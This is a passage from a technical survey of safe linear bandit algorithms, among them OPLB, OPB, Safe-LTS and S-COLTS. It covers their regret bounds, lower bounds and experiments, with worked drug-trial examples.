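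The cost width now comes from a smaller regression than the reward width, so the two are no longer equal. The proof needs the reward width to be at least as large as the cost width, or the bonus might not cover the loss. This holds because ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} is the largest value of x·v over all vectors v with ‖v‖_{V_t} ≤ 1, and the corresponding length in the smaller regression is the maximum over only those v perpendicular to x0, so it can't be larger.

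### With separate arms, the best lottery uses at most two

OPLB can be hard to compute, since it maximises a convex function over a large set of policies. The problem becomes easy for K separate arms, such as treatments with no ingredients in common. For this case Pacchiano and colleagues propose OPB (optimistic-pessimistic bandit). After n plays of an arm, its confidence width is √(2 log(1/δ′)/n), where δ′ is the permitted chance of error for a single bound. The learner adds κ widths to the average observed reward and one width to the average observed cost. It then chooses the probabilities π_1, …, π_K that

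maximise Σ π_i × (reward bound of arm i), subject to Σ π_i × (cost bound of arm i) ≤ b.

This is a linear program, and it always has a solution that uses at most two arms. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the bounds for three treatments are as follows:

| Treatment | Reward bound | Cost bound | Reward bound minus 2/3 of cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
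| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Treatment B alone satisfies the limit and has a value of 0.5. A lottery between A and C can give C a probability of 2/3, which also yields 0.5. A lottery between B and C can give C a probability of (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3) = 1/3, which yields 0.567. This is the best choice, and it does not use the safe treatment, A.

The last column shows why two arms are enough. The proof subtracts a penalty from each arm's reward bound, here 2/3 per unit of cost, and the best lottery uses only arms that tie for the highest result. Two tied arms, one with a cost below the limit and one above, can be mixed to meet the limit exactly, so adding a third can't improve the lottery. The learner can therefore solve the program by checking each arm alone and each pair, which means 10 options for four arms and 5,050 for a hundred. With m constraints, at most m + 1 arms are needed.

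Pacchiano and colleagues state the two probabilities correctly but swap them later in the same appendix. In the example, the swapped version would give C a probability of 2/3 and the lottery a cost of 0.5, which is over the limit.

An untested arm has no average cost, and the paper's convention of starting all widths at zero, taken literally, would make its cost appear to be zero. Since the paper assumes that expected costs are at most 1, the learner can use 1 as the cost bound instead. If the safe arm has zero cost and the limit is 0.4, the learner can then give an untested arm a probability of up to 0.4 from the first round.

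OPB has regret of order √(KT)/Γ, compared with K√T/Γ if the learner treats the arms as a K-dimensional linear problem. For a hundred arms, the difference is a factor of ten.

### A safe average is not a safe treatment

The guarantee in both OPLB and OPB covers the average cost of the policy, and Pacchiano and colleagues state that it does not cover "the pulled arm". In the example, one patient in three receives treatment C, whose expected cost may be 0.6, which is 50% above the limit. Such a violation is built into the policy, unlike one caused by noise or a failed confidence bound.

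The weaker rule allows a higher reward. If every treatment had to be safe, the best choice in the table would be B, with a value of 0.5 instead of 0.567. The lottery may be acceptable for a company that sends customers notifications and wants to keep the average opt-out rate low. But in a clinical trial, a patient who receives treatment C is not protected by the chance that the draw could have gone differently.

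### The four-arm experiment

Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on four arms, the first of which was the safe one, with random rewards and costs of 0 or 1. The average rewards were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the average costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. They lowered the cost limit step by step to 0.2 and averaged the results over 10 runs. Regret rose as the limit fell. The average cost stayed within the limit, and the reward approached that of the best policy.

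The fourth arm has the highest reward and a cost of only 0.2, so always playing it is the best policy at every limit they used. Because the best policy doesn't change, the rise in regret reflects slower learning. Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.2 raises κ from 3.5 to 11, which makes the learner explore much more.

At a limit of 0.2, the learner also can't certify the fourth arm on its own, because the cost bound stays above the true cost. If the bound is 0.22, the learner can play the fourth arm with a probability of at most 0.91. Playing the safe arm the rest of the time lowers the reward by about 0.05 per round. This loss shrinks as the bound tightens.

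The experiment doesn't include a case in which the best policy randomizes between arms. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy would play the first and fourth arms half the time each, for a reward of 0.4, and each play of the fourth arm would reach twice the limit.

The follow-up paper, *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, adds tests on randomly generated problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms. The safe arm had zero reward and zero cost, and the other arms' average rewards and costs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Pacchiano and colleagues tested limits of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, with ten random problems per setting, and again found more regret at lower limits.

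### What the later paper improved

The follow-up paper, which appeared in 2024 and which Pacchiano and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, reduces the bonus factor to

κ = 1 + 2(1 − r0)/Γ.

The earlier proof left out the reward that the safe action contributes to the mixture. With that reward included, the mixture loses only (1−γ)(r\* − r0), which is at most (1−γ)(1 − r0). If a company's current strategy has a reward of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2, κ falls from 11 to 3. In the drug trial, the safe action is no treatment, which has zero reward, so κ doesn't change. The new argument also allows negative rewards, but the learner has to know r0 or estimate it by playing x0 first.

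The paper also introduces LC-LUCB (linear constraint linear UCB), which keeps the cost of every action within the limit. It uses the same widened bonus but picks an action from P_t instead of a policy. The proof compares this action with the mixture γx\* + (1−γ)x0, which must now be an available action itself, so the regret bound requires an action set that is star-shaped around x0. OPLB doesn't need this condition because it can randomize over actions. LC-LUCB is close to GenOP, but its safe action need not be the origin.

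The regret of LC-LUCB is of order (1 + (1 − r0)/Γ)d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem gives κ as the leading factor, but the argument supports only κ + 1, as in the 2020 proof, because the optimistic reward vector can be κ widths from the estimate and the true vector one more width away on the other side. Replacing κ with κ + 1 at most doubles the bound.

For non-linear rewards and costs, the later paper replaces the widened reward bonus with one based directly on cost. For a given policy, let D be the difference between the highest and lowest average cost consistent with the data. The algorithm adds (1 − r0)D/Γ to the policy's ordinary optimistic reward. The mixture argument still works, because the pessimistic cost of the best policy is at most b + D, and mixing with the safe action scales D by γ. In the linear case D is 2w, which gives the factor 2(1 − r0)/Γ again. The guarantee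 still covers only the average cost.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with the Thompson sampling algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, which chooses actions using random draws of the parameters. On sets of ten rays in ten dimensions, with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret on average over 10 runs and stayed within the limit. It also had lower regret when the action set was a unit ball in five or ten dimensions. To make the optimisation over the ball manageable, they let LC-LUCB choose only among randomly drawn rays.

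## Shrinking randomly sampled candidates: Thompson sampling

ROFUL and OPLB both add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, and this bonus makes the best action hard to compute. Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random noise instead. In a linear bandit, the learner draws a random vector η in each round, computes

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η,

and plays the action with the highest reward under θ̃_t, as if the sampled values were true. The learner then has to maximise only a linear function.

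The matrix V_t^(−1/2) makes the noise larger in directions that the learner has tried less. Suppose V_t is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, as in the worked round for ROFUL. Suppose also that β_t = 1 and the estimated benefits of the two drugs are 0.8 and 0.6. If both entries of η are 1, the sampled benefits are 0.9 and 1.1, and the learner favours the second drug. If both are −1, the sampled benefits are 0.7 and 0.1, and it mostly uses the first.

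If the entries of η are independent standard normal variables, the noise in the reward of an action x has a standard deviation of β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, which equals the confidence width. The estimated reward of x\* is at most one width too low, so the noise makes up for the error whenever it exceeds one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The learner is then optimistic. It doesn't have to be optimistic in every round, because a constant chance of optimism is enough to bound the regret. However, η has a length of about √d, so a sampled reward can be wrong by about √d widths. The regret bound is therefore of order √(d³T), compared with d√T for exact optimism.

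### Safe-LTS samples only the reward

Safe-LTS (safe linear Thompson sampling), from Moradipari and colleagues, was the first safe version with a regret guarantee. The learner samples θ̃_t as above but treats costs cautiously, so it plays the action in the pessimistic set P_t with the highest sampled reward. The safe action is the origin.

As with OPLB, x\* may lie outside P_t, and the proof again uses a mixture that the learner never plays. If w is the confidence width of x\*, the shrunken action αx\* with α = b/(b + 2w) is in P_t. Its sampled reward reaches θ·x\* if

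θ̃_t·x\* ≥ (1 + 2w/b) θ·x\*.

The estimate may be w too low, and θ·x\* is at most S, so the noise may have to add as much as (1 + 2S/b)w. Ordinary noise adds at least w in 16% of rounds. Multiplying η by 1 + 2S/b therefore restores the same chance of optimism, whatever w is. GenOP widens its bonus by the same factor, which is 6 in the drug trial with S = 1.

Moradipari and colleagues suggest normal noise with *variance* 1 + 2S/b, but keeping the chance at 16% requires a *standard deviation* of 1 + 2S/b. With a variance of 6, the noise reaches six widths in only 0.7% of rounds. The regret bound still holds, but it grows roughly in inverse proportion to this chance.

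In simulations with four dimensions and 10,000 rounds, Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as ordinary Thompson sampling that knew the true safe set. It always beat a method that maximises the ordinary upper confidence bound over P_t. When that method's bonus was widened by 1 + 2S/b, it did better than Safe-LTS on many random problems but did badly on one problem that Moradipari and colleagues chose. They conclude that the widened version does not achieve √T regret in general. However, the later proofs for OPLB and GenOP show that widening the bonus gives that rate, so the bad result probably reflects the short run or the approximation used to compute the bonus.

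Moradipari and colleagues also tried reducing the noise steadily to zero over the run, because P_t approximates the safe set better over time. This lowered the regret, but no proof covers the decreasing noise.

### One round of S-COLTS

Gangrade and Saligrama sample the costs as well as the reward. Their algorithm, S-COLTS (scaling constrained linear Thompson sampling), lets the candidate leave the pessimistic set and then shrinks it toward x0, a step they take from ROFUL. Once the learner has estimated the safety margin, each round goes as follows:

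1. If the width at x0 is too large compared with the estimated margin, the learner plays x0 and skips the remaining steps.
2. It draws a vector ζ uniformly from the sphere of radius √(3d). It then computes θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ and, for each constraint i, the sampled cost vector ã_i = â_i − β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ.
3. It finds the candidate x̃_t, the action in X that maximises θ̃_t·x subject to ã_i·x ≤ b_i for every i.
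4. It finds the largest weight γ_t between 0 and 1 for which γ_t x̃_t + (1−γ_t)x0 passes the pessimistic test for every constraint.
5. It plays this mixture and records the reward and the costs.

The pseudo-code in the paper gives the played action as γ_t x̃_t alone, while the text gives the full mixture. The two agree when x0 is the origin. Otherwise the text is right, because step 4 certifies only the mixture. For example, if every patient must receive one unit of drug in total, γ_t x̃_t contains less than one unit, so it isn't an available action.

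Take the example above with estimated costs of 0.5 for each drug, a limit of 0.65 and no treatment as x0. Suppose that in one round ζ is (1.47, 1.96), which has length √6. The sampled benefits are then 0.95 and 1.58, and the sampled costs are 0.35 and −0.48. The candidate is (0.51, 0.86), with a sampled cost of −0.23. Its pessimistic cost, which doesn't use the sample, is 1.12. The weight is therefore 0.65/1.12 = 0.58, and the learner plays (0.30, 0.50).

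The opposite draw, −ζ, makes the second drug look useless and toxic. The candidate is then a full dose of the first drug, whose pessimistic cost is 0.6, so the learner plays it without shrinking it.

The noise affects only the choice of candidate, so it can't weaken the safety guarantee.

### Why reward and costs share one random vector

S-COLTS adds the noise to the reward vector and subtracts the same noise from every cost vector. When ζ raises an action's apparent reward, it also lowers its apparent cost under every constraint. Gangrade and Saligrama call this a coupled noise design.

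For x\* to be a possible candidate, its sampled costs must stay within the limits, and for the draw to be optimistic, its sampled reward must be at least θ·x\*. Each estimate may be wrong by one width in the unhelpful direction. With shared noise, all these errors are covered if

ζ·(V_t^(−1/2) x\*) ≥ ‖x\*‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

This is a single condition, however many constraints there are. Gangrade and Saligrama find by simulation that it holds with probability at least 0.28 in any dimension. They call this event local optimism because it concerns the sampled values at x\*.

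Safe-LTS needs extra noise because the set it optimises over may not contain x\*. In S-COLTS, the sampled feasible set contains x\* whenever local optimism holds, so the noise doesn't have to grow as the limit tightens. A small margin still raises the regret, but through the shrinking step.

If each constraint had its own noise, every draw would have to be favourable at once. With nine constraints, normal noise and every estimate wrong by a full width, the chance of that would be 0.159 to the tenth power, or about one in 100 million. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for sharing the noise in their quantum version of the algorithm.

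Gangrade and Saligrama tested this on a two-dimensional problem whose safe set is a regular polygon with 10 to 1,000 sides, where each side is one constraint. As they added sides, the rate of local optimism hardly changed with shared noise but fell exponentially with independent noise.

The effect on learning may be milder than this suggests. Even with independent noise, the best sampled reward over the whole sampled feasible set reached θ·x\* at a stable rate, though less often than with shared noise. On a separate problem with nine constraints, and without the shrinking step, independent noise led to about three times the regret of shared noise but reduced the total violation by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody has proved that the regret with independent noise grows more slowly than T.

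### Unsaturated candidates

Local optimism matters because it rules out candidates that the learner should already know to be poor. Write

M_t(x) = (1 + √(3d)) β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}

for the most by which a sampled reward or cost of x can differ from the true one. The first part of the factor covers the estimation error and the second covers the noise. An action is *saturated* if its reward gap Δ(x) exceeds M_t(x), and *unsaturated* otherwise. Gangrade and Saligrama take these terms from an analysis of ordinary Thompson sampling by Agrawal and Goyal.

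With two drugs, M_t(x) is about 3.4 confidence widths. An action with a reward gap of 0.05 is saturated if its width is 0.01, because 0.034 is less than 0.05. If its width is 0.1, it is unsaturated, and trying it would still be informative.

The sampled reward of a saturated action is at most θ·x + M_t(x), which is less than θ·x + Δ(x) = θ·x\*. Under local optimism, x\* is in the sampled feasible set and has a sampled reward of at least θ·x\*, so the maximiser must be an unsaturated action. Local optimism holds with probability at least 0.28 in each round, so the wait for an unsaturated candidate is less than four rounds on average.

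Zhang and colleagues can't rely on such short waits, because their quantum learner repeats one action for a whole stage to estimate its reward and costs, so an unlucky draw could waste many queries. Their learner therefore makes several draws before each stage, solves the sampled problem for each one, and shrinks the feasible candidate with the highest sampled reward toward x0. With δ = 0.01, their formula requires 44 draws in the first stage and 73 in the tenth, which makes it very likely that at least one draw in every stage is optimistic.

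### The interpolation that only the proof uses

In S-COLTS, an unsaturated candidate has a reward gap of at most M_t(x̃_t), a bound that the proof can sum over rounds. For a round t with a saturated candidate, the proof uses the last earlier round s in which the candidate was unsaturated and the learner did not have to play x0 instead.

In S-COLTS, the feasible set changes with every draw, so the earlier candidate x̃_s may violate the sampled constraints of round t. Its sampled reward could then exceed that of x̃_t. This could not happen without unknown constraints, because x̃_s would still be available in round t.

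The proof therefore moves x̃_s toward x0 until it satisfies them. In round s, the sampled cost of x̃_s was within the limit, so its true cost is at most b + M_s(x̃_s). Its sampled cost in round t is then at most b + E, where

E = M_s(x̃_s) + M_t(x̃_s).

Step 1 of the algorithm ensures that M_t(x0) is at most a third of the margin, so the sampled cost of x0 is at most b − 2Γ/3. The mixture

σx̃_s + (1−σ)x0, with σ = Γ/(Γ + 3E),

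therefore satisfies the sampled constraints of round t. For Γ = 0.4 and E = 0.1, σ is 0.57. The lever rule would allow 0.73, but the smaller weight is enough for the proof.

Since this mixture was available in round t, its sampled reward is at most that of x̃_t. The true reward gap of x̃_t is therefore at most that of the mixture, plus the value of M_t at each of the two actions. The gap of the mixture is

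σΔ(x̃_s) + (1−σ)Δ(x0).

The first term is at most M_s(x̃_s), because x̃_s was unsaturated. The second is at most 3EΔ(x0)/Γ, so it also shrinks as the learner gathers data. The learner never computes σ and can't tell which past candidates were unsaturated, since saturation depends on the unknown reward of x\*.

The potential lemma applies only to played actions, so the proof still has to replace the width of each candidate with that of the action actually played. The pessimistic cost of x̃_t is at most b + M_t(x̃_t), and that of x0 is at most b − 2M_t(x0). The weight formula then gives

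2(1−γ_t)M_t(x0) ≤ γ_t M_t(x̃_t).

By the triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at most M_t(x_t) + (1−γ_t)M_t(x0), where x_t is the played mixture. Subtracting the last term from both sides gives (1−γ_t)M_t(x0) ≤ M_t(x_t), and hence

γ_t M_t(x̃_t) ≤ 2M_t(x_t).

The same bound at round s covers the earlier candidate, because σ is no larger than the weight the learner used in that round.

### The regret bound

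With probability at least 1−δ, S-COLTS never breaks a constraint, and its regret is of order

(1 + Δ(x0)/Γ)√(d³T),

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term of order d²Δ(x0)/Γ² for the rounds spent on x0. The factor in front reflects the cost of returning to the safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama published the result at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

The bound depends on the number of constraints only through logarithms. Its extra factor of √d compared with ROFUL comes from the length of the noise vector. Gangrade and Saligrama note that all known computationally efficient algorithms for linear bandits have this extra factor, with or without unknown constraints.

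As with ROFUL, the action set only has to be star-shaped around the safe action, because both interpolations move toward x0.

### Computation per round

Methods that choose from the pessimistic set impose second-order cone constraints, which bound the length of a vector by a linear function. These constraints are convex, but solvers handle them more slowly than linear ones. A good learner also plays mostly in one direction, so the confidence ellipsoid defined by V_t becomes long and thin, which makes the problem harder to solve. Gangrade and Saligrama say that tenfold slowdowns are "not uncommon".

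The table compares the main step of each method. The regret column leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the safe action.

| Method | Main problem in each round | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimism, as in ROFUL or LC-LUCB | NP-hard in general | d√T |
| Relaxed optimism over the pessimistic set | 2d problems with cone constraints | √(d³T) |
| Safe-LTS | 1 problem with cone constraints | √(d³T) |
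| S-COLTS | 1 problem with linear constraints | √(d³T) |

NP-hard means that no known method solves every case efficiently. If X is a polytope, S-COLTS only has to solve a linear program and run a one-dimensional search for the weight. It doesn't have to solve the linear program exactly, since an error of 1/t in round t leaves the regret bound essentially unchanged.

The advantage over Safe-LTS may depend partly on how the programmer writes the constraints. All m cone constraints contain the same norm, so the programmer can add one variable u, require β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ u, and then impose â_i·x + u ≤ b_i for each i. This leaves one cone constraint and m linear ones. Gangrade and Saligrama mention a similar way of combining the constraints but did not test it.

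### The S-COLTS experiments

Gangrade and Saligrama compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints. They took the cost vectors from the rows of a published network matrix and scaled each to length 1. Every entry of an action lay between 0 and 1/3, every entry of θ was 1/3, and every limit was 0.27. The safe action was the origin. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 50,000 rounds, with δ = 0.1.

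The main experiments used a noise radius of 0.5 for both algorithms instead of the theorem's √27, or about 5.2. Shorter pilot runs of a variant without shrinking had tested 41 noise levels, and nearly all candidates were already unsaturated at 0.5. Because of the smaller radius, the regret theorems don't cover the main experiments, although the safety guarantee still does. Gangrade and Saligrama recommend small noise in practice but warn that it doesn't always work.

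| | S-COLTS | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations in 100 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Median regret | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Total running time | 18.70 minutes | 96.66 minutes |

Over five million rounds each on a consumer laptop, S-COLTS ran about 5.2 times as fast as Safe-LTS. To keep the timing fair, Gangrade and Saligrama alternated between the two algorithms round by round. They used MATLAB's linear solver for S-COLTS and its cone solver for Safe-LTS. They left out the other safe algorithms because, in earlier tests, those had similar regret and took about 18 times as long to run as Safe-LTS.

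With δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows a violation in up to about ten of the 100 runs. None occurred, which suggests the confidence bounds are wider than necessary, at least on this problem. Using the origin as the safe action also made the task easier. Its cost is known to be zero, so the learner could skip the initial plays of x0 and never had to return to it to reduce its width. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much regret those rounds would add when the safe action's cost is unknown.

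## What strict safety costs in regret and information

A learner that plays a mixture of two actions also gets a mixture of their rewards. Write Δ(x) = θ·(x\* − x) for the reward gap of an action x. Because the reward is linear, the gap of the mixture is

Δ(x(γ)) = γΔ(x̃) + (1−γ)Δ(x0).

The first term is the loss from a poor candidate, which a learner without a safety limit would also have. The second is the loss from falling back on the safe action x0, which depends on how much weight x0 needs and how low its reward is.

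### The factor 1 + Δ/Γ

Let x0 be the origin and choose the candidate as ROFUL does. The candidate's gap is then at most 2W̃, twice its confidence width. Multiplying by γ turns this into 2W, twice the width of the played action. The weight on the safe action, 1 − γ, is at most 2W/Γ. Putting both into the identity gives

Δ(x(γ)) ≤ 2(1 + Δ(x0)/Γ)W.

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the widths W, so the regret is of order (1 + Δ(x0)/Γ)d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This argument doesn't need ROFUL's fallback weight and gives a smaller constant than the proof that uses the weight. In the earlier example with two drugs and 50,000 rounds, the bound falls from about 27,000 to about 17,000.

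S-COLTS has the same factor in front of its √T term. Gangrade and Saligrama call it the "price" of always being safe and note that it appears in all known regret bounds for hard enforcement in linear bandits. If the safe action has a reward gap of 0.3, the factor is 4 for a margin of 0.1 and 31 for a margin of 0.01.

Since only the ratio of gap to margin matters, a very safe action with a poor reward can increase regret as much as a good action close to the limit. In the two-drug trial, giving no treatment has a gap of 0.79 and a margin of 0.4, so the factor is about 3. If the learner instead starts from x\* with every dose reduced by 5%, the gap falls to 0.039 and the margin to 0.02, so the factor is still about 3. Shrinking x\* by any amount reduces its reward and its cost in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

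A full dose of the second drug alone is a better starting point than either. Its gap is 0.19 and its margin is 0.2, which gives a factor of 1.9.

When the learner doesn't know the cost of x0, the regret of S-COLTS includes both the √T term and a term of order d²Δ(x0)/Γ² from the rounds it spends on x0. This second term is 20 times larger when x0 is the reduced version of x\* than when x0 is no treatment, because Δ(x0) and the margin Γ are both 20 times smaller.

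### Shrunken actions teach less

Playing x adds xxᵀ to V_t, the matrix that measures how well past actions cover each direction. If x0 is the origin, the shrunken candidate γx̃ adds only γ² times as much as the full candidate x̃. At γ = 0.5, the learner therefore needs four rounds to get as much information as one round at full size would give. For example, halving a dose halves its effect on the patient but not the measurement noise, so the learner must average four measurements to halve the noise too. If x0 is not zero, the same factor of γ² applies to the component of the candidate perpendicular to x0.

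The learner also loses more reward for the same information. Suppose the candidate has a gap of 0.1 and the safe action a gap of 0.8. The learner loses 0.45 in each round at γ = 0.5, so it loses 1.8 over the four rounds, compared with 0.1 for the single full-size round that it can't yet risk. It would lose less with a lottery. If it plays the candidate itself with probability 0.5 and the safe action otherwise, it gets a full-size observation every two rounds on average and loses 0.9 over those two rounds. But the safety limit then holds only on average.

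Shrinking still explores, because the played action keeps the candidate's direction. Each round reduces the candidate's width, which raises γ, and the next round then teaches more. Take a drug whose full dose costs exactly the limit of 0.4, and suppose for simplicity that the estimated cost is correct, that β_t stays at 1 and that V_t starts at 1. The learner keeps proposing the full dose and shrinking it toward no treatment. The first weight is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. After that it develops as follows:

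| Weight γ reached | Width of the full dose | Rounds with shrinking | Rounds at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 33 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 219 | 99 |
| 0.91 | 0.04 | 906 | 624 |

The learner needs more than five times as many rounds to reach the first width, but about 1.5 times as many to reach the last. Most of the delay comes early, when γ is small. The regret bound already includes this delay because it sums the widths of the actions the learner plays, not of its candidates.

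### What any safe learner must pay

For K separate arms and a limit on the average cost of each lottery, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

max(√(KT), 1/Γ²).

The first term is the usual lower bound for bandits without a limit. The second comes from two trials that differ in the cost of a single arm:

| Arm | Reward | Cost in the first trial | Cost in the second trial |
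|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 1/8 | b − Γ | b − Γ |
| B | 1 | b + 2Γ | b + 2Γ |
| C | 1/2 | b + 2Γ | b − Γ |

In the first trial, the best lottery plays A two thirds of the time and B one third, for a reward of 0.42. Arm C is useless there, because each play of C uses up room under the limit that B could have used, and loses 0.5 in reward. In the second trial, C should replace A, which raises the reward to 0.67, so a learner that never tries C loses 0.25 per round there. To avoid that loss, a learner has to try C often enough to detect a cost difference of 3Γ, which takes on the order of 1/Γ² plays. Those plays are wasted if the learner is in the first trial.

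(The printed proof uses rewards four times as large, outside the range that the theorem allows, and overlooks that B still belongs in the best lottery of the second trial. Correcting both changes only the constants.)

In the later paper, Pacchiano and colleagues refine the second term to (1 − r0)/(21Γ²), where r0 is the reward of the safe action. This term is ten times smaller when r0 is 0.9 than when r0 is 0.

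This lower bound doesn't match the upper bound of order √(KT)/Γ. With four arms, a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, the two terms of the lower bound are 2,000 and 100, while the upper bound is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound shows that a separate term of order 1/Γ² is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle whether 1/Γ has to multiply √T.

A different pair of trials shows that it does. Suppose a good arm costs exactly b in the first trial and b + 1/√T in the second. After T noisy measurements the learner still can't reliably tell which trial it is in, so to be safe it must act as if it were in the second. By the lever rule, it then has to give the safe arm a weight of at least

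(1/√T)/(Γ + 1/√T)

in every round. For T = 10,000 and Γ = 0.1, this is 9%. In the first trial that weight is unnecessary. If the safe arm has a reward gap of 0.3, it costs about 270 in total, close to Δ√T/Γ = 300.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses this construction, and *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound of the same form. Both papers let an adversary choose the losses, but the argument also works with fixed rewards. The factor Δ/Γ is therefore a property of the problem, at least when the learner has no better safe action to find.

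### Finding a safer starting point

Often there is one. Let Γ_max be the largest margin that any action or lottery has, which may be much larger than the margin of the x0 that the learner happens to know. Zuo and Stradi show that only Γ_max has to multiply √T. Their algorithm, which also covers multi-step decision problems, first looks for an option with a large margin and mixes each one it tries with x0 to stay safe. It stops when it can certify a margin of at least half the optimistic estimate of Γ_max, and then uses the new option as its safe action. The regret is of order

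√T/Γ_max + 1/(Γ·Γ_max),

if we keep only T and the margins and ignore logarithms. With Γ = 0.01, Γ_max = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a learner that keeps relying on x0.

They also prove that both terms are necessary, even with three arms. For the second term, they compare two trials with the same two high-reward arms. Only one of these arms has the large margin in each trial, and their costs are swapped between the trials. A lottery that is safe in both trials can give the two arms a total probability of only about Γ/Γ_max. Each observation of them carries information of order Γ_max², so a round yields about Γ·Γ_max on average. The learner therefore needs about 1/(Γ·Γ_max) rounds (about 1,000 in the example) to find out which arm is safe, and it spends most of them on x0.

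The safe action with the largest margin isn't always the best choice, because these bounds use the largest possible reward gap for every safe action. In the two-drug trial, giving no treatment has the largest margin, but giving the full dose of the second drug has the smaller factor.

More accurate measurements reduce the regret that safety adds, but don't eliminate it. For their quantum learner, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Δ(x0)·min(T, 1/Γ), which holds even if the learner knows Γ exactly. The learner's error in estimating a cost can fall roughly as 1/n after n queries, instead of 1/√n, so the bound contains 1/Γ instead of 1/Γ².

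### Regret or violation must reach √T

A learner can avoid the factor Δ/Γ by accepting small violations, but it still can't avoid √T altogether. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) proves this second point using the example of a single drug. The dose x is between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the constraint is ax ≤ 1/4. The unknown a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2 for some small κ.

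The best dose is close to 0.5. A dose of 0 earns about half a unit less reward, and a full dose exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. If the learner knew the safe set, it would only have to compare the ends of an interval, and its regret could grow as slowly as log² T.

But the learner must locate the end of the interval from noisy data. For T = 10,000 and κ = 0.01, the largest safe dose is either 0.495 or 0.505, and 10,000 measurements are barely enough to tell which. If the learner gives a dose below about 0.5, it loses at least 0.005 per round in the case where 0.505 is safe. If it gives a higher dose, it exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025 per round in the other case. For any algorithm, either the total loss or the total excess over the limit must therefore reach the order of √T.

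The total violation is the sum over rounds of the amount by which the true cost exceeds the limit, and rounds below the limit do not offset those above it. Hard enforcement keeps the total violation at zero, but its regret grows as √T. Soft enforcement can instead keep regret at zero while the total violation grows as √T.

### DOSS, E-COLTS and R-COLTS

DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection) chooses the same kind of candidate as ROFUL but plays it without shrinking. When the confidence bounds hold, this action's reward gap and excess cost are each at most twice the confidence width, so the regret and total violation are both of order d√T. A safe action must exist, but DOSS doesn't need to know one at the start, and Γ doesn't appear in its bounds.

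Gangrade and colleagues show that the regret grows only like log² T when the action set and the safe set are polytopes. A corner of a polytope in d dimensions is a point where d constraints hold with equality. DOSS always plays a corner of some polytope that fits the data. If it picks the wrong set of constraints, the width there must be large, which can happen only about log² T times. If it picks the right set, its optimism places the corner slightly too far out, so the reward is at least as high as that of x\* and the error is a constraint violation. The proof requires that the constraints meeting at x\* are not redundant. In the single-drug example, DOSS gives the largest dose that might be safe, while a strictly safe learner gives the largest dose already established as safe.

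Finding the candidate is as hard for DOSS as for ROFUL, so Gangrade and Saligrama propose two sampling methods. Both use shared noise, as S-COLTS does, but play the sampled candidate without moving it toward the safe action.

E-COLTS (exploratory COLTS) draws one sample per round and adds forced exploration, cycling through a fixed set of actions that covers every direction. It assumes a convex action set in which some action has a positive margin, but the learner doesn't have to know which one. Its regret bound holds for every such action x at once:

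(1 + Δ(x)/Γ(x))√(d³T) plus a term of order 1/Γ(x)⁴.

Over a long run, the learner benefits from the best reference action without finding it. In a polytope version of the two-drug trial, for example, it could benefit from a factor like the second drug's 1.9 even if doctors had suggested no treatment. However, the fourth power makes 1/Γ⁴ equal 10,000 for a margin of 0.1, compared with 100 for the 1/Γ² in S-COLTS, because E-COLTS spreads its exploration over all directions instead of concentrating on one safe action.

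R-COLTS (resampling COLTS) requires only that a safe action exists, even one with no margin. In each round it draws many samples, solves the problem for each and plays the solution with the highest sampled reward. A single draw is optimistic with probability at least 0.28, so with δ = 0.1, about 70 draws in round 1,000 make it nearly certain that at least one is optimistic. The number of draws needed grows with log t but doesn't depend on the number of drugs or constraints, unlike the number of problems in the relaxed optimistic search.

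The table leaves out logarithmic factors, except in the bound for polytopes.

| Algorithm | Safe action | Order of regret | Order of total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROFUL | known (the origin), with margin Γ | (1 + Δ/Γ)d√T | 0 |
| S-COLTS | known, with margin Γ | (1 + Δ/Γ)√(d³T) + d²Δ/Γ² | 0 |
| DOSS | must exist | d√T, or d² log² T for polytopes | d√T |
| E-COLTS | must exist, with some margin | best (1 + Δ/Γ)√(d³T), plus a 1/Γ⁴ term | √(d³T) |
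| R-COLTS | must exist | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

### When small violations are acceptable

Gangrade and colleagues argue for soft enforcement partly because a safe action with a margin can be hard to find, and the regret bounds for hard enforcement don't account for the search. Even giving no treatment may not provide a margin. Suppose doctors must accompany each dose of one drug with at least a proportional dose of a second, which controls its side effects. The constraint on the doses x₁ and x₂ is then a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving neither drug makes the left side exactly zero, which leaves no margin, so interpolation can't start there.

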